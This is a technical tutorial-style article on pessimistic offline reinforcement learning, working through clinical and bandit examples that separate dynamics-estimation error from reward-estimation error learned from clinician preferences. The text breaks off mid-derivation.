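# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning: separating dynamics error from reward-estimation error

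## The problem: fixed data, an unknown reward and a policy to choose

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An algorithm searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Usually it learns by trial and error, acting, observing what follows and adjusting, often over millions of rounds in a game or a physics simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm instead receives a fixed record of decisions that other people or programs made, and it must choose a policy before anyone has tried that policy out.

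Offline reinforcement learning is most attractive where learning by trial and error would harm people. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, online education and customer relations as examples. The environment in these settings includes people, who are hard to simulate accurately, and an algorithm that experiments is likely to do harm early on, before it has learned much. Hospitals already hold years of treatment records that an offline algorithm could use instead.

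Such records often lack a reward. The file on an intensive-care stay lists measurements, drugs and doses, but no number for how well each decision served the patient, and a sensible number is hard to invent afterwards. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, regard this as the fundamental bottleneck of clinical reinforcement learning. One way around it is to ask clinicians for comparisons, which are easier to give than numbers. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose asking an expert which of two courses of treatment is better and fitting a reward to the answers.

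The resulting policy can perform poorly because the learner (the algorithm together with whoever runs it) misjudges how patients respond to treatment or what the clinicians want for them. The main theoretical tool against both errors is pessimism, which means ranking policies by an estimate that is very probably no higher than their true value. Pessimism yields an upper bound on the total loss, and the bound splits into one term for each kind of error.

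### States, actions and value

The standard model is the finite-horizon Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a horizon $H$ (the number of decisions in one episode), a transition function $T$ and a reward function $R$. Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Every episode starts from the same state $s_1$, which keeps the formulas short without any real loss of generality. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes how this model applies to a hospital. The state is a summary of the patient's history, the action is the treatment, and the behaviour policy (the policy that produced the data) is the clinicians' prescribing habits.

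The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If a doctor noticed something that affected both the treatment and the outcome but did not record it, the assumption fails, and the guarantees that depend on it no longer hold.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of choosing each action in each state, and it may differ from step to step. One episode under $\pi$ produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$. The return of the trajectory is the sum of its rewards, $R(\tau) = \sum_h R(s_h,a_h)$, which the theory takes to lie between 0 and some known $R_{\max}$. The value of the policy is its average return:

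$$V^{\pi}_{T,R} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi,T)}\left[R(\tau)\right].$$

The subscripts are needed because a policy's value under the true $T$ and $R$ can differ from its value under the learned $\hat{T}$ and $\hat{R}$.

There is a second way to write value, and most of the later algebra rests on it. Let the occupancy $d^{\pi}_{T,h}(s,a)$ be the probability that a patient under policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and receives action $a$ at step $h$. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the expected reward at step $h$ is each possible reward times its probability, so

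$$V^{\pi}_{T,R} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}_{T,h}(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

In this form the dynamics enter only through the occupancy and the reward enters only through $R$.

In an invented example, every patient arrives unstable and gets two rounds of treatment, so $H = 2$. Treatment A is mild and stabilises an unstable patient with probability 0.6. Treatment B is harsher but succeeds with probability 0.8. Giving A earns a reward of 1 if the patient is stable and 0.2 if the patient is unstable. B's side effects reduce either reward by 0.1. A is always better in the last round, because there is no later state to influence, so only the first treatment remains to be chosen. The expected total reward for "B, then A" is calculated as follows:

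| Step | State and treatment | Occupancy | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstable, B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | stable, A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | unstable, A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The value is 0.94. The same sum for "A, then A" gives 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.88, so B is the right way to start.

A single wrong number can make the learner pick A. If it estimates the success rate of B at 0.7, the estimated value of starting with B falls to 0.86. If it has the success rate right but sets the side-effect penalty at 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.84. The first mistake is about dynamics and the second about reward, but both lead the learner to pick A and reduce the value to patients by 0.06.

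### Why the learner cannot measure its own loss

That 0.06 is the suboptimality of the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$, the quantity that Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, and most later work set out to bound:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat{\pi}) = V^{\pi^*}_{T,R} - V^{\hat{\pi}}_{T,R}.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Both values use the true $T$ and $R$, not the learner's estimates. Some theorems replace $\pi^*$ with another policy, and the policy used, whether $\pi^*$ or another, is called the comparator policy.

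In much of machine learning, an error of this sort is easy to estimate. If a program sorts images into two classes, we can count its mistakes on 1,000 labelled images that were set aside. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed error rate is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true one with 95 per cent probability. Jiang and Xie point out that both training and testing rely on this kind of estimate, and that it carries over badly to policies. The held-out images are the kind the program will classify in use, but the patients in the records were treated under the behaviour policy, and the learner must estimate what would have happened under a different one.

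The simplest correction is importance sampling, which reweights each logged trajectory by how much more likely the new policy was to produce it. Jiang and Xie show its weakness with a problem that has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy chooses each action with equal probability at every step, and the new policy always takes the first action. Over 20 steps, a logged trajectory matches the new policy with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and every other trajectory gets weight zero. The problem is still easy, because each action makes up about half the data. A learner that uses the Markov property can estimate the effect of each action separately and combine these estimates to calculate the new policy's value.

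The value of an untried policy can therefore be estimated, but the estimate is only as good as $\hat{T}$ in the states the new policy would reach, and the learner never observes those visits. Estimation is even harder in the hospital case, because importance sampling and its successors assume that the logs contain rewards. Even knowing $V^{\hat{\pi}}_{T,R}$ exactly would not be enough to calculate the suboptimality, because that also requires the value of the optimal policy, and nobody knows that policy. Theory can instead provide a bound that the suboptimality exceeds only with small probability, given stated assumptions about the data.

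### Two datasets

The learner has two datasets. The offline dataset contains $N$ logged transitions, each a triple of state, action and next state. For example, 500 hospital stays of 20 decisions each give $N = 10{,}000$. The preference dataset contains $K$ comparisons, each a pair of trajectories with a label showing which one a clinician preferred. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, fit the dynamics model $\hat{T}$ to unlabelled trajectories and the reward model $\hat{R}$ to labelled pairs. They fit both by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the function that makes the observed data most probable.

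The logs need not come from sensible decisions. Jin and colleagues allow the actions to follow any scheme, even an adversarial one, as long as the next states come from the true dynamics. The methods discussed here use the $N$ transitions only as evidence about $T$, and estimate $R$ from the $K$ comparisons. They do not try to infer the reward from the logged actions by assuming that doctors mostly do what they think best.

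To learn from a comparison one needs a model of how people answer. Nearly all of this literature uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the clinician prefers $\tau_1$. If the two returns are equal, it is 0.5. If the return of $\tau_1$ is higher by 1, it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73, so the clinician picks the better course roughly three times in four. If the return is higher by 3, it is about 0.95.

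Small differences in return take many comparisons to detect. In the invented hospital, suppose two patients both recover after the first round, one on A and the other on B. Their returns are 1.2 and 1.1, so under the model clinicians prefer the milder course with probability 0.525. Distinguishing that from 0.5 by two standard errors takes about 1,600 answers to the same question. Yet whether B is worth giving depends on how much its side effects count in the reward.

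The model also makes the strong assumption that all the answers come from one reward function, so it cannot distinguish two clinicians who want different things for their patients from one clinician who is unsure.

The formula uses only the difference of returns, which limits what any number of comparisons can reveal. Adding 0.5 to every reward in the two-step example raises every return by 1 but leaves every difference, and therefore the probability of every answer, unchanged. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, note that such a shift is undetectable but also harmless, since it raises the value of every policy equally and so preserves their order and their suboptimality. It does complicate pessimism, because comparisons identify the reward of one trajectory only relative to another, as Zhan, Uehara and colleagues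 (2023) observe in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A cautious estimate of value therefore has to be relative to some reference. Comparisons can reveal the scale of the reward, however, since doubling every reward would raise the probability of 0.73 to 0.88, and enough answers would show the change.

### Coverage

The usefulness of the two datasets depends on how often they include each action, as well as on their size. Suppose the records hold 10,000 first-round decisions and the clinicians, wary of side effects, chose B in only 1% of them. The estimated success rate has a standard error of about 0.005 for A, based on 9,900 patients, and 0.04 for B, based on 100. B's true success rate is 0.8, but starting with B looks worse than starting with A if the estimate for B falls below 0.725, which is slightly less than two standard errors below the true rate. If the clinicians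 had chosen A and B equally often, the same 10,000 records would have given a standard error for B of less than 0.006.

This match between the data and the policy under consideration is called coverage. Clinicians chose B in only one in 100 of the logged first-round decisions, so a model can fit the records very well on average and still be badly wrong about B. That error affects every episode of a policy that starts with B. The coverage coefficient measures how much larger an error can be on a policy's own trajectories than on the data. Here, the ratio of how often the first treatment occurs under the policy to how often it occurs in the data is 100 for the policy that starts with B and about 1 for the policy that starts with A. If no clinician had ever given B, the ratio would be infinite, and ten times as many records of the same kind would not help.

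Requiring the data to cover every policy is usually too demanding. In Go, for example, almost every combination of position and move is reachable under some policy (Che, 2025, *A Tutorial*). With pessimism, it is enough for the data to cover the comparator policy. Comparisons need coverage too. If clinicians see only pairs of courses in which everyone received A, their answers give no information about the side effects of B.

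### What would reduce the loss?

A hospital with such a bound will want to improve it. It could collect more records, which raises $N$. It could keep both datasets and look for a better offline algorithm, the procedure that turns the logs and a reward estimate into a policy. Or it could choose its questions to the clinicians more carefully, so that each of the $K$ answers gives more information about the reward. The last option is appealing because human feedback is expensive and slow to obtain, as Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) stress in *OPRIDE*.

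Which of these is worth paying for depends on which error contributes most to the bound. If the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.30 and 0.25 of that comes from the dynamics, then complete knowledge of the reward would still leave a bound of 0.25, and money spent on clinicians' time is mostly wasted. Pace and colleagues accordingly aim no lower than the suboptimality that would remain if the learner knew the true reward. They note that this level is not strictly a floor, because mistakes can cancel. In the example above, a learner that puts the success rate of B at 0.7 but also underrates its side effects, at 0.05, estimates a value of 0.91 for starting with B and picks the right treatment. The larger of the bound's two terms also need not be the larger source of the loss that patients actually suffer, because a bound covers the worst case that the data and assumptions allow.

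## Why choosing the policy with the best guaranteed value limits the loss

The learner cannot calculate its own suboptimality, but it can limit it with a two-line argument. Write $V(\pi)$ for the true value $V^{\pi}_{T,R}$. Suppose the learner can compute, for every policy, a number $L(\pi)$ that is no higher than $V(\pi)$, and that it picks the policy $\hat{\pi}$ with the largest $L$. Then

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; V(\pi^*) - L(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; V(\pi^*) - L(\pi^*).$$

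The first inequality holds because $L(\hat{\pi}) \le V(\hat{\pi})$. The second holds because $\hat{\pi}$ maximises $L$, so $L(\hat{\pi})$ is at least $L(\pi^*)$. The right-hand side is the amount by which $L$ underrates the optimal policy. The bound does not depend on how much $L$ underrates any other policy.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call this inequality folklore and could not trace it to an earlier paper. Its only assumption about $L$ is that it is a valid lower bound, so if $L$ is valid with 95 per cent probability, the guarantee holds with 95 per cent probability. It applies whether $L$ is low because the learner is unsure of the transitions or unsure of the reward. Later sections build $L$ from sets of models and rewards that fit the data. If comparisons reveal value only relative to some reference policy, the same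 two steps work with $V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $V(\pi)$. The learned policy falls short of any policy $\pi$, optimal or not, by at most $V(\pi) - L(\pi)$. This is why, as Jiang and Xie put it, a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well.

A greedy learner takes its estimates at face value and picks the policy with the highest $\hat{V}(\pi)$. Its loss satisfies

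$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \big[V(\pi^*) - \hat{V}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat{V}(\hat{\pi}) - V(\hat{\pi})\big].$$

This bound also contains the error on the policy that the learner chose, and the learner chose it because its estimate was high. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, an effect that decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Guaranteeing a small loss for the greedy learner therefore requires ruling out a large overestimate for every policy it might choose. This is hard because even a problem with two actions and 20 states has more than a million deterministic policies.

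### A bandit example

A bandit is a decision problem with one state and one decision ($H = 1$), and its actions are called arms. Suppose a bandit has 100 arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1. One arm has a mean reward of 0.7, and the other 99 each have a mean of 0.5. The logs hold 1,600 results for the better arm and one for each of the others. Unlike the hospital's logs, these include rewards, as do the logs in the theorems below.

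The greedy learner picks the arm with the highest average. The better arm's average is about 0.7, while each of the others has an average of either 0 or 1. The probability that all 99 others returned 0 is $2^{-99}$, so the learner almost surely picks an arm that was lucky once, and loses 0.2. A million more results for the better arm would not help, because its average would still be about 0.7.

The pessimistic learner subtracts a margin of error from each average. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of $n$ results between 0 and 1 exceeds the true mean by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. Setting $\delta = 0.05/100$ ensures that all 100 lower bounds hold together with probability at least 95 per cent, and gives a margin of $1.95/\sqrt{n}$. The margin is 0.049 for the better arm and 1.95 for each of the others. The better arm's lower bound is then about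 0.65, and no other arm's can exceed $1 - 1.95 = -0.95$, so the learner picks the better arm and loses nothing.

The pessimistic learner's loss is very probably at most 0.10, about twice 0.049, because the better arm's average may be 0.049 too low and the learner subtracts another 0.049. The greedy learner's bound is $0.049 + 1.95$, or about 2, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1.

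Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a more extreme example, a bandit in which one arm with a mean of 0.99 has 10,000 samples and 999 arms with means of 0.01 have one each. Greedy choice picks a bad arm with probability above 0.9999 and loses 0.98 in expected reward. They argue that real tasks resemble this bandit, because most policies are bad, good ones are rare, and there is too little data to estimate the value of more than a few accurately.

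The penalty helps only because it differs between arms. Subtracting 1.95 from all 100 averages would not change their order, and neither would subtracting a Hoeffding margin if every arm had the same number of results.

### Three sources of loss

In a problem with several steps, an error at one step feeds into the estimates for all earlier steps. Jin and colleagues keep track of this by comparing each estimate with what it should have been, given the estimate for the following step. Let $\hat{Q}_h(s,a)$ be the learner's estimate of the total reward from step $h$ onwards if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\hat{V}_h(s)$ be the average of $\hat{Q}_h(s,a)$ over the actions that $\hat{\pi}$ takes in $s$. A learner that knew the true $R$ and $T$, but still relied on its own $\hat{V}_{h+1}$, would calculate

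$$(\mathbb{B}\hat{V}_{h+1})(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat{V}_{h+1}(s').$$

This operation is the Bellman backup. The error introduced at step $h$ is $\iota_h(s,a) = (\mathbb{B}\hat{V}_{h+1})(s,a) - \hat{Q}_h(s,a)$, which is positive where the estimate is too low.

To find the loss, add and subtract $\hat{V}_1(s_1)$, the learner's own estimate of how well $\hat{\pi}$ will do. At step 1 this estimate differs from the truth by $-\iota_1$, plus whatever difference remains at step 2 in the state that the true dynamics lead to. Repeating this up to step $H$ gives $\hat{V}_1(s_1) - V(\hat{\pi}) = -\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[\iota_h]$. The same unrolling along the optimal policy's path gives $V(\pi^*) - \hat{V}_1(s_1)$, with an extra term because $\hat{V}_h$ averages over the actions of $\hat{\pi}$ and not those of $\pi^*$. Added together:

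$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat{\pi}) = \underbrace{-\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi^*_h(a \mid s_h) - \hat{\pi}_h(a \mid s_h)\big)\hat{Q}_h(s_h,a)\Big]}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

Both kinds of expectation use the true dynamics. The optimisation error is zero or negative if the learner always takes the action with the highest $\hat{Q}_h$. Intrinsic uncertainty is the error along the optimal policy's path, and that path does not depend on the data.

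Spurious correlation is harder to control because the same data determine both $\hat{\pi}$ and the errors $\iota_h$. If $\hat{\pi}$ were independent of the errors and the estimates were unbiased, this term would average zero. Jin and colleagues show how large it can become in a bandit where every arm has a true mean of 0 and rewards have Gaussian noise with variance 1. The term then equals the largest sample average, which is about 2.5 on average with 100 arms and one sample per arm.

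In the 0/1 bandit above, the greedy learner estimates its lucky arm at 1 when the true mean is 0.5, so spurious correlation contributes 0.5. Intrinsic uncertainty contributes almost nothing, since the learner's estimate of the better arm's mean is accurate to within about 0.01. The optimisation error is $0.7 - 1 = -0.3$. These three terms sum to the loss of 0.2.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues remove the spurious correlation with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It needs an uncertainty quantifier, a function $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ computed from the data. With probability at least $1 - \xi$, the estimated backup $\hat{\mathbb{B}}\hat{V}_{h+1}$ must lie within $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ of the true one for every state, action and step at once. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step. The algorithm sets $\hat{V}_{H+1} = 0$ and works backwards from $h = H$ to $h = 1$:

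1. Estimate the backup $\hat{\mathbb{B}}\hat{V}_{h+1}$ from the data and compute $\Gamma_h$.
2. Subtract the penalty: $\bar{Q}_h = \hat{\mathbb{B}}\hat{V}_{h+1} - \Gamma_h$.
3. Clip $\bar{Q}_h$ to the range from 0 to $H - h + 1$, the most that the remaining steps can pay, and call the result $\hat{Q}_h$.
4. Let $\hat{\pi}_h$ take the action with the highest $\hat{Q}_h$ in each state.
5. Set $\hat{V}_h(s)$ to that highest value and go on to step $h - 1$.

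Pessimistic value iteration subtracts $\Gamma_h$ from its estimates, whereas online algorithms often add a similar term as a bonus to encourage trying actions with little data.

The proof that this works is short. Suppose $\Gamma_h$ does bound the error everywhere. Before clipping, the error at step $h$ is

$$(\mathbb{B}\hat{V}_{h+1})(s,a) - \bar{Q}_h(s,a) = \big[(\mathbb{B}\hat{V}_{h+1})(s,a) - (\hat{\mathbb{B}}\hat{V}_{h+1})(s,a)\big] + \Gamma_h(s,a).$$

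The bracket lies between $-\Gamma_h$ and $\Gamma_h$, so the whole expression lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$. Clipping preserves these bounds. The upper limit never takes effect, because $\bar{Q}_h$ is no higher than the true backup, which cannot exceed $H - h + 1$. Raising a negative $\bar{Q}_h$ to 0 makes the error smaller but not negative, because the true backup is at least 0. Therefore $0 \le \iota_h \le 2\Gamma_h$ everywhere.

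Since no $\iota_h$ is negative, spurious correlation adds nothing to the loss. The optimisation error adds nothing either, because step 4 picks the action with the highest estimate. Only the intrinsic uncertainty remains:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat{\pi}) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi^*}_{T,h}(s,a)\,\Gamma_h(s,a).$$

The sum runs along the path the optimal policy follows under the true dynamics. The learner knows neither that policy nor the dynamics, so it cannot compute the bound, but it still benefits from good data on that path.

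The two-round hospital example shows how this protection can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the rewards are known, the estimated success rates happen to equal the true ones, and the records again hold 9,900 first-round patients on A and 100 on B. Hoeffding margins that hold for both rates with 95 per cent probability are 0.015 for A and 0.148 for B. Stabilising a patient is worth 0.8 in the next round, so the penalties are 0.012 and 0.118. Starting with A then scores $0.88 - 0.012 = 0.868$ and starting with B scores $0.94 - 0.118 = 0.822$. The pessimistic learner picks A, while the greedy learner would have picked B. The pessimistic learner therefore loses 0.06, which is well inside the guarantee of 0.24. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a pessimistic policy avoids regions with little data even if their true value is high.

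### The linear case and the lower bound

The general theorem leaves open how to compute $\Gamma_h$. Jin and colleagues work it out for linear Markov decision processes, in which a known list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ describes each state and action, and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The learner estimates the backup by ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small coefficients. The penalty is

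$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum_{i} \phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)\,\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over the logged trajectories and $\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dN/\xi)}$ for some constant $c$. The square root is small if the logs contain many examples with similar features. If every state and action has a feature of its own, the penalty reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{1 + n_h(s,a)}$, where $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair occurs at step $h$ of the logs.

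Substituting this penalty into the general bound gives

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat{\pi}) \le 2\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi^*}_{T,h}(s,a)\,\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}.$$

If the logs cover the optimal policy's path well, the bound on the loss is proportional to $d^{3/2}H^{5/2}/\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as much data. One factor of $\sqrt{d}$ in $\beta$ arises because $\hat{V}_{h+1}$ depends on the same data as the regression. Jin and colleagues can remove this factor by using a separate part of the logs for each step, but each regression then has fewer examples, which increases the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. Splitting the logs therefore tightens the bound if the horizon $H$ is smaller than the number of features $d$.

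Poor actions do not raise the bound on the loss, even if they occur often in the logs. The learned policy can therefore outperform the behaviour policy, which a learner that only imitated the logs could not do.

Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset for which the suboptimality, divided by the sum of expected square roots above, averages at least a fixed positive constant. In their construction, the first action leads to one of two states, a good one that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or a bad one that gives 0. Action 1 reaches the good state slightly more often than action 2 in one version of the environment, and the two actions are swapped in the other. The gap in probability is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records for the two actions. No statistical test can reliably tell the versions apart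 with so few records, so every algorithm has a substantial chance of choosing the wrong action in at least one of them, which lowers the expected return by the gap times $H - 1$.

No algorithm can therefore avoid the intrinsic uncertainty in every problem. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of $\beta$, which is not small and grows with $dH$. The lower bound also doesn't show that pessimism is better than other methods. The two competing actions in the construction have similar numbers of records, so their penalties are nearly equal and a pessimistic learner chooses between them much as a greedy one would.

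### Is pessimism the best rule?

Xiao and colleagues tested the stronger claim that pessimism is the best way to choose from fixed data. They studied bandit rules that score each arm by its average plus $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of results for that arm. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy and a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic. They held the counts fixed and measured each rule's expected loss under the reward distributions that were worst for it. Every rule with $\alpha$ up to the width of a confidence interval came within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible worst-case loss. In the worst case, the best arm may be among those with the fewest results, and no rule can reliably find it.

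Swapping the means in the invented bandit gives the arm with 1,600 results a mean of 0.5 and the others means of 0.7. The greedy learner then picks an arm whose results were high by luck and loses nothing, while the pessimistic learner picks the arm with 1,600 results and loses 0.2.

| Problem | Greedy loss | Pessimistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Arm of mean 0.7 has 1,600 results; 99 arms of mean 0.5 have one each | 0.2 | 0 |
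| Arm of mean 0.5 has 1,600 results; 99 arms of mean 0.7 have one each | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hospital, 1% of first-round records on B | usually 0 | usually 0.06 |
| Hospital, 50% of first-round records on B | 0 | 0 |

Xiao and colleagues' bounds explain the pattern. Pessimism does well if at least one good arm has many results. Optimism does well if there is a good arm and every arm worse than it has many results, as in the hospital, where treatment A is worse and nearly all the records are about A. The condition for optimism is harder to meet when there are many arms. In simulations with two arms, each rule did better half the time. As the number of arms grew, with a random half or quarter of them well sampled, pessimism soon did better almost every time.

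Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there are problems on which the ratio of its loss to that of some other reasonable rule grows without limit as the data grow. They could justify pessimism only under a different criterion, which divides the loss by the error with which a statistician could estimate the best arm's value if told which arm it is. This ratio stays within a logarithmic factor of a constant for pessimism but can grow faster for greedy and optimistic rules. So the claim that pessimism is uniquely optimal depends on giving less weight to large losses when the data contain little information about the best policy. The inequality $V(\pi^*) - V(\hat{\pi}) \le V(\pi^*) - L(\pi^*)$ still holds.

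### How much pessimism, and of what kind?

Buckman and colleagues allow the learner to apply only a fraction $\alpha$ of the penalty, from 0 (greedy) to 1 (fully pessimistic). If $w(\pi)$ is the width of the uncertainty about a policy's value, their bound is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat{\pi}) \le \min_{\pi}\big\{V(\pi^*) - V(\pi) + (1+\alpha)\,w(\pi)\big\} + (1-\alpha)\max_{\pi} w(\pi).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ always minimises the bound. Raising $\alpha$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 times the width for one policy and subtracts 0.1 times the largest width for any policy, so the bound never rises. It therefore does not support the claim that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the extremes. Any case for partial pessimism has to rest on how learners perform in typical problems, where the worst case does not occur.

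Buckman and colleagues' experiments are more about the kind of pessimism than the amount. In a small grid world, where the learner can count how often each action occurs, a penalty based on uncertainty did better than greedy learning, imitation and a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. They tested only the last of these penalties on four simplified Atari games, because they had no usable measure of uncertainty for neural networks. In one game, Freeway, it barely improved on imitation, while the greedy learner was close to optimal on data of intermediate randomness. This penalty does not shrink as the data grow, so it may keep the learner from the optimal policy even with unlimited data. The Freeway result is therefore evidence against this penalty, but not against penalties based on uncertainty. The subtitle of *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) makes a similar claim in general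 terms: "The structure is more important than the amount of pessimism".

### Optimistic exploration of a learned model

*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses optimism at a different stage, when generating simulated data. Many offline algorithms fit a dynamics model and train the policy on trajectories simulated in it. MOPO, an earlier example, subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from the reward, which also discourages the policy from exploring uncertain parts of the model. Zhai and colleagues train a second policy with the uncertainty added to the reward, so that it explores those parts. They then relabel its trajectories with penalised rewards and train the final policy on them, together with the logs and more cautious simulations.

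In a toy task, the logs covered only the middle of a square, and the highest reward lay in one corner. The new method's policy reached the corner and MOPO's never did, although both final policies were trained on the same penalised rewards. The new method matched or beat the alternatives on eight of 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots, and outscored its pessimistic baselines by 30 per cent overall. However, on the dataset of random movements by a one-legged hopping robot, it scored 9.2, against 31.7 for MOPO.

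These results do not contradict the basic argument, because the final policy is still pessimistic, but they cast doubt on the argument's assumption that the learner finds the policy with the highest $L$. If the learner stops at a policy whose $L$ is $\varepsilon$ below the maximum, the bound on its loss grows by $\varepsilon$, which a better search would reduce. A purely optimistic version, with no penalty at any stage, also sometimes beat MOPO, and this is harder to reconcile with pessimism. It agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that the best rule depends on the problem, and it counts against any claim that a penalty always improves the policy in practice.

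### Learning without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replaces the penalty with a Bayesian approach. It interprets conservative algorithms as planning for the worst environment in a plausible set. A Bayesian learner instead starts with a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each environment is, updates it with the data, and averages over environments using the updated probabilities as weights.

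Explicit pessimism is not the only protection against the optimizer's curse. The invented bandit shows that averaging over a prior can have the same effect as a penalty. If the learner's prior treats every mean between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each arm, an arm's expected mean after a single success is $2/3$, not 1. The better arm's expected mean is about 0.70, so the learner picks it. With the means swapped, the well-known arm's expected mean is 0.50, and the learner picks a lucky arm, which is again the right choice. In the hospital example, the learner also starts with B, given a uniform prior on the success rates and the estimates used above.

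However, this protection comes from the prior. If the learner had instead used a prior density proportional to the mean, which favors high means, a single success would put its estimate of an arm's mean at $3/4$. It would then pick a lucky arm in the original bandit and lose 0.2, as the greedy learner does. A Bayesian learner does best on average over the environments its prior describes, whereas the pessimistic guarantee holds in each environment separately and needs no prior.

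## Splitting the loss into dynamics error and reward error

A pessimistic learner loses at most $V(\pi^*) - L(\pi^*)$, the amount by which its lower bound on the optimal policy's value falls below the true value. To shrink this gap, a hospital needs to know how much of it comes from the dynamics and how much from the reward. Jin and colleagues' algorithm does not separate the two, because their logs contain rewards and a single regression estimates the current reward and the value of the next state together. A hospital that learns the dynamics from logs and the reward from comparisons can separate the two errors.

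It does so with two confidence sets, which are collections of models that still fit the data. Let $\mathcal{T}$ contain the transition functions consistent with the logs and $\mathcal{R}$ the reward functions consistent with the comparisons. The lower bound is the policy's lowest value under any combination of the two:

$$L(\pi) = \min_{\tilde{T} \in \mathcal{T},\, \tilde{R} \in \mathcal{R}} V^{\pi}_{\tilde{T},\tilde{R}}.$$

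If the two sets contain the true dynamics and the true reward, this minimum cannot exceed $V(\pi)$. Let $\hat{T}$ and $\hat{R}$ be a pair that attains it, so that $L(\pi) = V^{\pi}_{\hat{T},\hat{R}}$. This pair can differ between policies.

### Two exact splits

Fix a policy and write $d$ for its occupancy under the true dynamics and $\hat{d}$ for its occupancy under $\hat{T}$. Its true value is the sum of occupancy times reward over all steps, states and actions, which we can abbreviate as $\langle d, R\rangle$. This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in $d$ for a fixed $R$ and linear in $R$ for a fixed $d$. The gap is $\langle d, R\rangle - \langle \hat{d}, \hat{R}\rangle$, and there are two natural ways to break it up. Adding and subtracting $\langle d, \hat{R}\rangle$ gives order A:

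$$V^{\pi}_{T,R} - V^{\pi}_{\hat{T},\hat{R}} = \underbrace{\langle d - \hat{d},\, \hat{R}\rangle}_{\text{dynamics term}} + \underbrace{\langle d,\, R - \hat{R}\rangle}_{\text{reward term}}$$

Adding and subtracting $\langle \hat{d}, R\rangle$ gives order B:

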